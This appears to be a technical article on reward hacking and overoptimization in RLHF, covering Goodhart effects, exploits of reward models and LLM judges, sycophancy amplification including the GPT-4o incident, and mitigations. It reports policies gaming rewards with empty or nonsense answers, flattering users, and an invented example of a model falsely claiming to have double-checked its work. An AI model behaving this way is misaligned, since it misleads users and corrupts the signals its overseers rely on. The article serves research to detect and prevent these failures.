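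Where the peak falls is very sensitive to $\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.4, the gold score peaks at a divergence of about 20. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.3 moves the peak to about 106 and raises the best gold score from 1.8 to 3.1. In the experiments, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every size of proxy, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxies grew. With a larger reward model, the policy could therefore train for longer before its quality declined, and it was better at its peak.

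More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; below that, the proxies barely beat chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped considerably, but repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. This is mild evidence that larger policies don't find errors faster, though only two sizes were compared.

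The researchers also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a policy writes $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With this method, the gold score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. They chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. They tested the PPO formula less strongly, by extrapolating from low divergence to high, and it can't be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

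The gold model makes quality easy to measure, but it also removes human bias from the labels, because whatever it scores higher counts as better by definition. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. They measured the damage from a proxy that learned its labels imperfectly, and in ordinary RLHF, flaws in the labels add to that damage.

### Errors on ordinary responses and errors at the extremes

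Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people start to optimize for it. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen, and Gao and colleagues used these four categories to interpret the curves.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. A response with a high score probably has some luck in it, and the expected share of its lead that reflects real quality is

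$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If noise and quality vary equally, half of any gain in the score is a gain in quality. Quality still rises with the score, so this kind of error alone can't explain the observed decline in quality.

Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the relation between score and quality no longer holds outside the range of the training data. They suggest that $\beta$ measures this effect, and that the regressional effect appears as the gap between $\alpha$ and the slope of the proxy score. This reading of the two fitted constants is plausible, but they did not test it by examining the responses.

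Causal Goodhart involves a spurious feature, such as length, that can correlate with quality without causing it. Adversarial Goodhart requires a policy that deliberately manipulates its reward model, and "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" describes its models as too weak to do this.

Regressional and causal errors affect ordinary responses, so a developer could detect them with a sample that resembles the training data. Extremal errors appear only after the policy has moved away from that data. Both groups can include inherited and discovered exploits. Regressional errors come from noise in the reward model, which can depend on its random seed, and in that case no analysis of the labels would predict which responses benefit. The paper's example of extremal Goodhart is a reward model that keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps, which someone could predict from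 the preference pairs.

### When errors have heavy tails

The distribution of errors matters as well as their average size. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows.

The proof constructs a policy that behaves like the reference policy almost all the time. With probability $1/t$, it instead gives a response whose score is above a high threshold $t$. This raises the average score by at least about one point, however high the threshold. The KL divergence between the two policies depends on how rare such responses are under the reference policy.

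Suppose a policy raises its average score by one point by producing outputs that score above a threshold more often. If the reference policy's chance of scoring above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, a heavy tail, this requires a divergence of about 0.08 with a threshold of 100 and about 0.002 with a threshold of 10,000. The required divergence shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises, so a divergence penalty can't limit how many points the policy gains. If the chance is $e^{-t}$, a light tail, the two divergences are about 0.94 and 1.0, so raising the threshold doesn't help. When the extra score comes entirely from error, the policy in the heavy-tailed case achieves an enormous reward but is no better than the reference.

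Current reward models don't seem to have this problem. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of random or model-written texts, and most of the distributions looked roughly normal. They also used an optimizer to search for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would score very highly. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would raise its average reward by only about 0.03 points, at a divergence of about 13. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so more extreme scores may exist.

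If errors are light-tailed and also independent of quality, another of their theorems says that weakening the KL penalty makes true quality rise without limit. Gao and colleagues observed the opposite. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption is what fails, and they give an example. Let quality follow a standard normal distribution, and let the reward model make no errors except on middling responses, within one standard deviation of the average, where it has normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The scores are right on average at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores nearly all go to middling responses that got lucky, because truly excellent responses are rarer than large errors. (The paper puts their limiting quality at zero. By the formula it should be one, the top of the noisy range, but the conclusion is the same.)

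### Exploits that training has turned up

In the simplest cases, the reward is obviously incomplete. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small model trained to answer questions about charts, using a reward that checked only the answer's format. The reward rose 4.7-fold, while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. The policy was being trained on reasoning problems, and a large language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, rewarded each answer it judged to match a correct reference answer. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while its KL divergence rose sharply. It was writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge accepted as correct.

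The researchers then tried ten empty responses, including a blank space and a colon, on a range of judges and five sets of problems. The table compares how often the judges accepted these responses with how well the same judges agreed with people on normal answers. Agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Empty responses accepted, average (%) | Empty responses accepted, worst case (%) |
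|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Multi-sub RM (trained as a judge) | 0.91 | 1.1 | 11.5 |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o perform almost equally well on normal answers, even though Qwen2.5-72B accepts most empty ones. Larger size didn't prevent this, since the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did far worse than the 7-billion one. When the researchers hid the question from Qwen2.5-72B and showed it only the response and the reference answer, its average error on grade-school math fell from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps the judge had been solving the problem itself and crediting the response with the solution. On a more general set of reasoning questions, hiding the question reduced the error only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

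This is a very clear example of a discovered exploit. The judge had no preference pairs for the task, so there were none in which to count openers, and the researchers learned of the flaw because a policy had found it. But one collapsed run doesn't show how often this happens, and they also report a run that did not collapse.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) documents an exploit of a conventional reward model. The researchers trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on prompts from UltraFeedback. After one pass through the data, the model answered a request for presentation slides about chip design in aerospace with ornate nonsense about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "cosmic threads". Its win rate against its own starting point had dropped to 0.4% on AlpacaEval 2, while its reward had kept rising. Annotators are unlikely to have favored this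 style, though the researchers did not search the preference data for it.

Researchers can also train a policy to look for such errors. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues rewarded a policy for responses that one reward model, $R_1$, scores highly and another, $R_2$, scores poorly:

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 \text{ exceeds a threshold}\\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

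The threshold is the starting policy's average score on the same prompt, and the constant $C$ is large enough that a response scoring below the threshold always does worse than one scoring above it. The method found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. Nemotron-70B did not penalize gibberish in the middle of a long text, and Nemotron-340B rewarded text with no punctuation. In the pairs where the reward model scored the adversarial response higher, human raters preferred the ordinary one 79% to 100% of the time.

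The attacks transferred weakly to the Skywork model and not at all between the two Nemotron models. This pattern fits accidental errors specific to each model better than a bias common to their training data. But the policy was searching for disagreement, so the results show that reinforcement learning can reach these errors, not that ordinary training usually does. When Bukharin and colleagues instead trained a policy for three times the optimal duration, it fooled the reward models in only 18% to 24% of cases by the same human standard. In their experiments with a gold model, many responses from such a policy were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

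### Staying close to the reference policy

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy, on the assumption that the reward model is reliable there and makes its errors further away. Gao and colleagues found the penalty no more useful than stopping training early. When they varied the penalty coefficient, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference policy, as expected in the idealized loop. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

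Divergence is also a crude measure of how hard a policy has searched. PPO diverges much more than best-of-$n$ sampling to reach the same proxy score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest reward that any method could achieve at a given divergence. Best-of-$n$ came close to this limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. Evidently, some of the change to a policy during ordinary training is unrelated to reward, and a small, well-aimed change could exploit an error with very little divergence.

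### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models, on the assumption that they won't all make the same mistake. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways to combine the scores. Taking the mean still lets a policy exploit one member that badly overrates a response. Taking the lowest score is safe as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response. The third method subtracts a penalty from the mean when the members disagree.

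All three depend on how strongly the members' errors are correlated. If each of $k$ members has errors with variance $s^2$, and any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, then the variance of the average error is

$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

With five reward models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the ensemble's average error is 60% of a single model's, and adding more models can't reduce it below 50%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a corresponding result for the trained policy. If the models' errors are unbiased and average out, the policy's performance approaches that of training on the true reward as the ensemble grows, but errors the models share persist.

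Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when the members came from separate pretraining runs, which made their errors less alike. But policies still exploited flaws that every member had learned. Policies trained for helpfulness overused a formulaic style of answer, those trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. An ensemble can remove errors that come from chance in training, so it protects better against discovered exploits than against inherited ones.

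Disagreement also poorly predicts the quality of ordinary responses. Bukharin and colleagues measured disagreement as the difference between two reward models' scores, which is also what their attack maximizes. Its correlation with the gold score was only −0.05 among responses from the starting policy, compared with −0.70 among adversarial responses. A penalty for disagreement would therefore mostly add noise early in training and become informative only once the policy had started producing responses like the adversarial ones.

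### Limiting high rewards

Reward shaping leaves the reward model as it is and transforms its scores before the policy trains on them. Fu and colleagues found that scores and win rates rose together at first, and came apart when the reward model gave the policy's response more than about an 80% chance of beating a response from the reference policy. If high scores are the unreliable ones, it makes sense to reduce the incentive to pursue them. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), trains the policy on

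$$\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where $y_{\text{ref}}$ is a response from the reference policy. Moving from 3 points ahead of the reference to 10 points ahead is worth 7 points in ordinary training, but less than 0.05 under PAR.

The researchers compared PAR with other remedies, using win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length. These are some of the results:

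| Method | Best checkpoint (%) | After one pass through the data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with unmodified rewards | 70.5 | 0.1 |
| Clipping scores around their running mean | 70.6 | 0.0 |
| Averaging the weights of five reward models | 70.0 | 60.7 |
| Rescaling scores to between 0 and 1 | 69.0 | 67.0 |
| PAR | 69.4 | 70.8 |

No method made the best policy noticeably better. The methods differed in how long the policy stayed good, which matters to a developer who can't tell exactly when to stop training. PAR also kept the policy good through a second pass, although Fu and colleagues expect any policy to exploit its reward model eventually. Clipping probably failed because its limits follow the running mean, so they rise with the policy's scores.

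Shaping doesn't remove the exploit, because the sigmoid keeps responses in the same order and an overrated response still gets the highest reward. The KL coefficient in these runs was 0.005, so with rewards between 0 and 1 the optimal policy could still multiply the odds of such a response by up to $e^{200}$. The benefit of shaping must therefore come from how training proceeds. Fu and colleagues argue that very high rewards make the critic's predictions less accurate and the updates erratic. In support of this, GRPO, which has no critic, did not show reward hacking in the same setting even with unmodified scores.

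Bounding the reward also rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but it can cause a new one where extreme outcomes actually happen. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to avoid huge losses if its reward were based on clipped profits.

### Retraining on fresh responses

As the policy changes, developers can also repair the reward model by collecting labels on the policy's latest responses and training a new one. This depends on the annotators judging those responses correctly, since relabelling can't fix an error that the annotators share.

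Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If the policy covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant, then the final gold score is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

The extra term is $\beta d \log k$. Taken literally, the formula makes both the peak gold score and the distance at which it occurs proportional to $k$, so ten stages would produce ten times as much improvement as one. The researchers expected this to stop holding beyond some number of stages.

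*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of iterated RLHF with small Pythia models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the gains came within the first three rounds, and some over-optimization remained. This was not a clean test of the formula, because each round was long enough to cause over-optimization by itself.

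Training each new reward model on the labels from every round so far gave the best results, partly because it provided more data. But a reward model trained only on the latest labels, with no more data than in the first round, also prevented the collapse, so fresh responses help even without extra data. Restarting the policy from the reference model each round worked better than continuing with the previous round's policy, which often failed to recover from earlier over-optimization even with a better reward model. This was partly because its responses had become less varied, leaving the new reward model few better ones to reward.

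Generating the failures deliberately takes less work. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled these fragments wrong, and added them to a judge's 160,000 existing training examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted empty responses 0.1% of the time on average and agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did. None of the test phrases appeared in the added data, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of phrases to reject.

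Bukharin and colleagues retrained the reward model on the responses their adversarial policy had found, pairing each with an ordinary response marked as better. About 1,000 such pairs worked best, and adding more made the trained policy worse, perhaps because the attacks resembled one another. After two rounds of attack and retraining, the attack no longer succeeded, and RLHF could run for two to three times as many steps before quality declined. The procedure took three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF. It also needs a second reward model to recognize the bad responses, so it would miss any error that both models share.

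## How online training amplifies biases already in the data

The first errors an online policy exploits are often biases already in the preference pairs, though it can also exploit errors that nobody could have predicted from those pairs. If a reward model has learned to favor long answers, a policy that already writes some earns the extra reward from the first batch, without having to search for the error.

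### How much of the gain is length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured in *A Long Way to Go* how much of PPO's improvement came from longer responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to questions. Stack ranks answers to technical questions by readers' votes. RLCD contains dialogues in which a language model wrote one response when told to be helpful and another when told to be unhelpful.

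| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won (%) | 55.7 | 59.6 | 63.1 |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length (%) | 2 | 53 | 27 |
| Win rate against the starting model, learned reward (%) | 58 | 58 | 63 |
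| Win rate against the starting model, length as the only reward (%) | 56 | 59 | 64 |

For the fourth row, the researchers grouped responses by length in 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, rewards within groups hardly rose, so nearly all of the gain came from longer responses. The 2% figure is uncertain because few responses from the trained policy were as short as the original ones. Tripling the KL penalty made the lengths overlap more, and the figure rose to 15%. Stack may look better partly because its responses were already close to the maximum length.

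The last row comes from a second experiment, in which the team replaced the reward model with a formula that used only the number of tokens, $\mathrm{len}(y)$, and a target length $L$:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Policies trained on this formula did about as well as policies trained on the learned reward. The judges were language models simulating human annotators, and they may favor length, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the policy trained on the formula averaged only 118 tokens, about half as many as the policy trained on the learned reward. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave longer text, averaging 141 tokens, but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty made the difference by discouraging repetition, so the policy gained length through more descriptive writing instead.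 Without the penalty, the win rate on WebGPT was 53%.

These results come from early reward models. In 2026, Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, some newer and some older, and four penalized padding, so longer responses no longer earn more reward from every model. Recent reward models still strongly favor lists and headings, which a policy can add as easily as length.

### Small biases in the pairs, large biases in the reward

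Longer responses win only 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, yet the reward has a correlation of 0.72 with length. The correlation can be this high because it also depends on what else the reward model has learned. A model that scored responses by length alone would match 55.7% of the labels, and its scores would correlate perfectly with length. The actual model matched 61.5%, so it had learned rather little besides length.

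Singhal and colleagues also tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses in each training pair. For most pairs, the gap stayed close to zero. Where the gap was large, the model mostly favored the longer response, as it did in the great majority of its confident mistakes. The model struggled to learn from most of the data and relied on a small set of pairs that it could easily tell apart by length. Similarly, DPO can give length extra weight when the model measures quality poorly.

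Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, deliberately introduced biases of known size into preference data. They deleted the pairs in UltraFeedback that contained bold text or lists, then added pairs whose responses differed only in formatting, always marking the formatted one as chosen. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 similar pairs for each format. An unbiased model should prefer the formatted version about half the time.

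| Planted pairs, as a share of the dataset | Bold version preferred (%) | List version preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so roughly 100 planted pairs were enough to create a clear preference for lists. This would be harder with ordinary data, where some formatted responses lose, which limits the bias. The cleaned dataset has no formatted responses that lost. The two responses in each planted pair also differ only in formatting, so the reward model can fit these pairs only by scoring the formatting.

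### Which behaviours training amplifies

Even a strongly biased reward model may do little to a policy that rarely shows the behaviour in question. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases a behaviour and by how much. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let $p$ be the starting policy's probability of agreeing. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing responses and $m_0$ the average over the responses that correct the user. For the ideal policy of the RLHF objective, the probability of agreeing changes by

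$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. (Shapira and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse of the penalty coefficient; the formula here keeps the usual meaning.)

The factor $p(1-p)$ explains why common biases grow first. Suppose every agreeing response scores 0.1 points higher than every correction, and $\beta$ is also 0.1. The odds of agreeing then rise by a factor of $e$. A policy that agreed 20% of the time will agree 40% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time will agree 2.7% of the time. The same bias in the reward model therefore raises the first policy's rate of agreement by 20 percentage points and the second's by only 1.7.

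In the formula of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, average scores decide the outcome when the KL penalty is strong, and a few top scores can decide it when the penalty is weak. If all corrections score 0, while 99% of agreeing responses score −1 and the other 1% score 5, the average strongly favors correction. With $\beta = 10$, $m_1$ is 0.91 and $m_0$ is 1, so training reduces agreement. With $\beta = 1$, $m_1$ is 1.85 and training increases it. In the second case, the policy concentrates on a few overrated responses instead of amplifying a general preference for agreement, so this is closer to a discovered exploit.

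The paper then connects the average scores to the labels. Only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting response matter directly. For these pairs, the paper averages the log-odds that annotators choose the agreeing response. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the annotators and data are unlimited, the learned reward favors agreement when this average is positive and correction when it is negative.

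The average log-odds can favor one kind of response even when the other wins most comparisons. If agreeing responses win 60% of the time in nine tenths of the pairs and 1% of the time in the rest, they win 54% overall. But their average log-odds are −0.09, because the large negative log-odds in one tenth of the pairs outweigh the small positive log-odds in the others. The learned reward would then favor correction on average.

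To see how often real reward models favor agreement, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion or doubt. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Increasing $n$ in best-of-$n$ sampling raised the rate of agreement on those prompts and lowered it on the others, as the theory predicts.

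A version of the model trained with PPO also agreed with users more often than the starting model did, which is a little surprising because the reward favored correction on most prompts. Perhaps the gaps in reward were larger, or the starting policy less certain, on the prompts that favored agreement. The experiments did not trace the reward models' errors to particular labels. The theory attributes those errors to annotators because it assumes a perfectly trained reward model, but actual reward models can acquire preferences that barely appear in their training pairs, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found with vagueness.

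### One batch of responses or several

Zhang's team also tested how much of a reward model's bias reaches the policy. They used a reward model with planted preferences for bold text and lists, and a starting policy that rarely used bold. In the offline run, the starting policy wrote five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. Iterative DPO used the same prompts in three rounds of 20,000, with new responses from the updated policy in each round. The reward model scored the same number of responses in both DPO runs. The team also ran PPO.

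| Policy | Responses with bold (%) | Responses with lists (%) | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.4 | 27.0 | 10.2 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.1 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.8 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that online methods exploit the bias more efficiently. The table supports this strongly for bold text but only weakly for lists, where PPO ended up two points above offline DPO. This is probably because lists were much more common than bold text at the start. If responses to a prompt were independent, five samples would include both a list and a response without one for about 79% of prompts. They would include bold text for less than 2%, so offline training had few examples showing that bold text scores well. After one round of iterative DPO, the policy used bold about as often as the offline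 policy did. At that rate, about 19% of prompts in the next round would have a sample with bold text, so the reward model could reinforce it much more often.

The runs differed in their KL constraints as well as in their use of fresh responses. Iterative DPO replaced the reference policy after every round, so the KL penalty did not apply to changes made in earlier rounds. In the ideal case, three such rounds have the same effect as one round with a third of the penalty. PPO started with a KL coefficient of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO. Some of the extra bold text may therefore come from a looser constraint.

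A KL penalty does little to stop a policy from exploiting a common bias. Raising the share of responses with lists from 27% to 56% can take a KL divergence of as little as about 0.18, while raising a behaviour from one in a million responses to 27% takes at least 3.1. The penalty is therefore better at preventing behaviours the starting model rarely shows than at preventing overuse of common ones. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, responses grew longer than the starting model's even with the stronger penalty.

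The higher win rates in the last column partly reflect real improvement, but they don't measure how much. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo as its judge, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests that model favored the bold version of otherwise identical responses 89.5% of the time, counting ties as half. The length adjustment does not correct for this. Accuracy on grade-school math, which doesn't depend on a judge's preferences, rose from 76.9% to 80.5% with iterative DPO and fell to 73.6% with PPO.

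### Taking a known bias out of the reward

If online training amplifies a bias in the preference pairs, removing the bias from the pairs should change the policy. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at every difference in length. This worked well on Stack, where the policy's responses became shorter than the starting model's (148 tokens against 203) and won 57% of comparisons with standard PPO. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with length after balancing, so its preference for length did not depend simply on longer responses winning more often in the data.

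*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) keeps all the data and changes the reward model, which learns a quality score and a length score whose sum has to predict the labels. Extra terms in the loss increase the length score's correlation with the number of tokens and reduce the quality score's. The length score absorbs the annotators' bias and is then discarded, so the policy trains on the quality score alone.

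The researchers tested the method on 22,065 human comparisons from OpenAssistant. The correlation between quality score and length fell to −0.03, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. At the same average length, GPT-4 and a small group of students preferred the resulting policies to those trained on an ordinary reward model with a length penalty.

But a correlation near zero did not remove the reward model's length bias. The ordinary reward model matched the annotators' choice 86.8% of the time when they chose the longer response and 39.3% when they chose the shorter one. With *ODIN*, those figures were 82.4% and 45.4%, so the model still did worse than chance in the second case. One possible reason is that the loss measures correlation across responses to different prompts, whereas a preference pair compares two responses to the same prompt. Forcing the correlation to zero is also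 questionable, because it penalizes good long answers wherever longer answers tend to be better.

Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to formatting. Their reward model's preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5%, and its preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 53%. Its accuracy improved on reasoning and changed little elsewhere. Deleting every pair that contained either format also removed the preferences, but discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate.

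For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with a user's false belief. It subtracts

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

from the reward of every agreeing response to the prompt. Among all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy, this gives the one closest to the ordinary RLHF optimum. They did not test it in training. Using it would require a detector of agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors by endorsing a claim through selective framing instead of saying so outright.

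### User ratings in GPT-4o's reward

A version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in April 2025 shows that the balance between reward signals can matter as much as the bias in any one of them. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw it three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

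Adding a useful signal could have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores flattering answers 0.3 points below candid ones, while user ratings score them 0.5 points above. Candid answers have the higher total score as long as user ratings have less than 60% of the main signal's weight. Above that, training rewards the policy for flattery, even though neither signal has changed.

OpenAI had also tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Those tests relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, so they probably shared the bias of the new reward signal. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' response.

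With user ratings, unlike most preference data, the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this produces more sycophantic rewards than independent annotation does, because people who hold a mistaken belief will prefer answers that agree with it. Nobody has tested the conjecture on the GPT-4o data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how heavily it weighted the user ratings or how the model behaved without them. It also thought that the model's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases.

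### From a reward to the next model's training data

Biases can also pass from online training into later data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures, usually in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4.

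ChatGPT users could select a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so the word was about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses.

To find the cause, OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, though this percentage doesn't measure how much higher. The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions of the creatures also rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The same network responds with and without those instructions, so a habit rewarded under one prompt can spread to others.

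OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then strengthened the habit. Developers often use a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them. If those outputs contain creature metaphors, the next round starts with a model that already produces them, and the same reward can increase them again. For example, if a word appears in 0.1% of responses and each round of rewarded training triples its odds from where the last round ended, its share grows to 0.3%, 0.9% and 2.6% after one, two and three rounds.

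The KL penalty doesn't interrupt this loop, because each round measures divergence from its own starting model. Once that model has learned the habit through fine-tuning, the penalty discourages moving away from it. Removing the reward would stop the habit from growing further but wouldn't undo what the model had learned from the fine-tuning examples.

OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were similar verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses are excluded.

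If the fine-tuning data caused this increase, then a discovered exploit had become an inherited one, at least in a broad sense. An earlier policy had earned rewards for creature metaphors, and by the time of GPT-5.5 a search of the fine-tuning data could have found them. (Fine-tuning examples have no rejected responses, so the search could count the metaphors but not compare chosen and rejected responses, as is possible with preference pairs.) But GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have acted on it directly. A training run without the reused outputs would separate the two effects, but OpenAI does not report one.

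OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

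OpenAI doesn't explain why the reward favored creatures, or say whether it trained a reward model on preference pairs or prompted a language model to judge how nerdy an answer sounded. If it trained on pairs, the playful chosen responses may have mentioned creatures more often than the rejected ones, and the reward model would have inherited the exploit from that data. If it prompted a language model, that model could already have associated creatures with playful writing, which counting creature mentions in preference pairs would not reveal.

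A judge's preferences can pass to a policy even when they account for very little of the reward. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges with a hidden preference, such as for one animal over another, scored outputs of numbers or syllables, and the policies trained on those scores picked up some of the preference. In two of the settings, the part of the reward that differed between judges made up only a few percent of its variance. Removing that part ended the transfer, although training still changed the policy just as much overall. Replacing the scores with ranks made no detectable difference in two settings, which suggests that limiting the size of rewards would not have prevented the transfer.

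## How to tell inherited and discovered exploits apart

An investigator usually starts with a trained model and an unwanted behaviour, and must find the cause. The policy may have inherited the behaviour from the preference pairs, discovered it through a reward model's errors, or drifted into it during offline training. Seven tests help to distinguish these causes. They require the preference pairs, the reward model and earlier checkpoints, so outsiders can run them only on models whose developers publish them, as AllenAI does for OLMo.

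An invented example shows how to use the tests together. A developer trains a chat model with PPO, using a reward model learned from 80,000 preference pairs. Before PPO, 0.2% of the model's answers falsely claim that it has "double-checked" the result. Afterwards, 40% do. Annotators may have favored the claim because they found it reassuring, or the reward model may overrate it even though nothing in the labels explains why.

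### Auditing the preference pairs

The easiest test is to find the pairs in the preference data where only one response has the feature, and count how often that response wins. If the behaviour is inherited, the response with the feature should win more than half of these pairs, even when the two responses are equally good. If the exploit was discovered, the feature should show no clear lead or appear too rarely to measure, though drift can also produce a behaviour that has no lead in the data.

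Comparisons of preference data have to hold response quality fixed because it can reverse the result. Blank and colleagues looked at pairs in OLMo 3's preference data in which only one response endorsed the user's premise. That response won 87.3% of the time when the premise was true and 10.6% when it was false. A single count of agreement would have combined the true and false cases.

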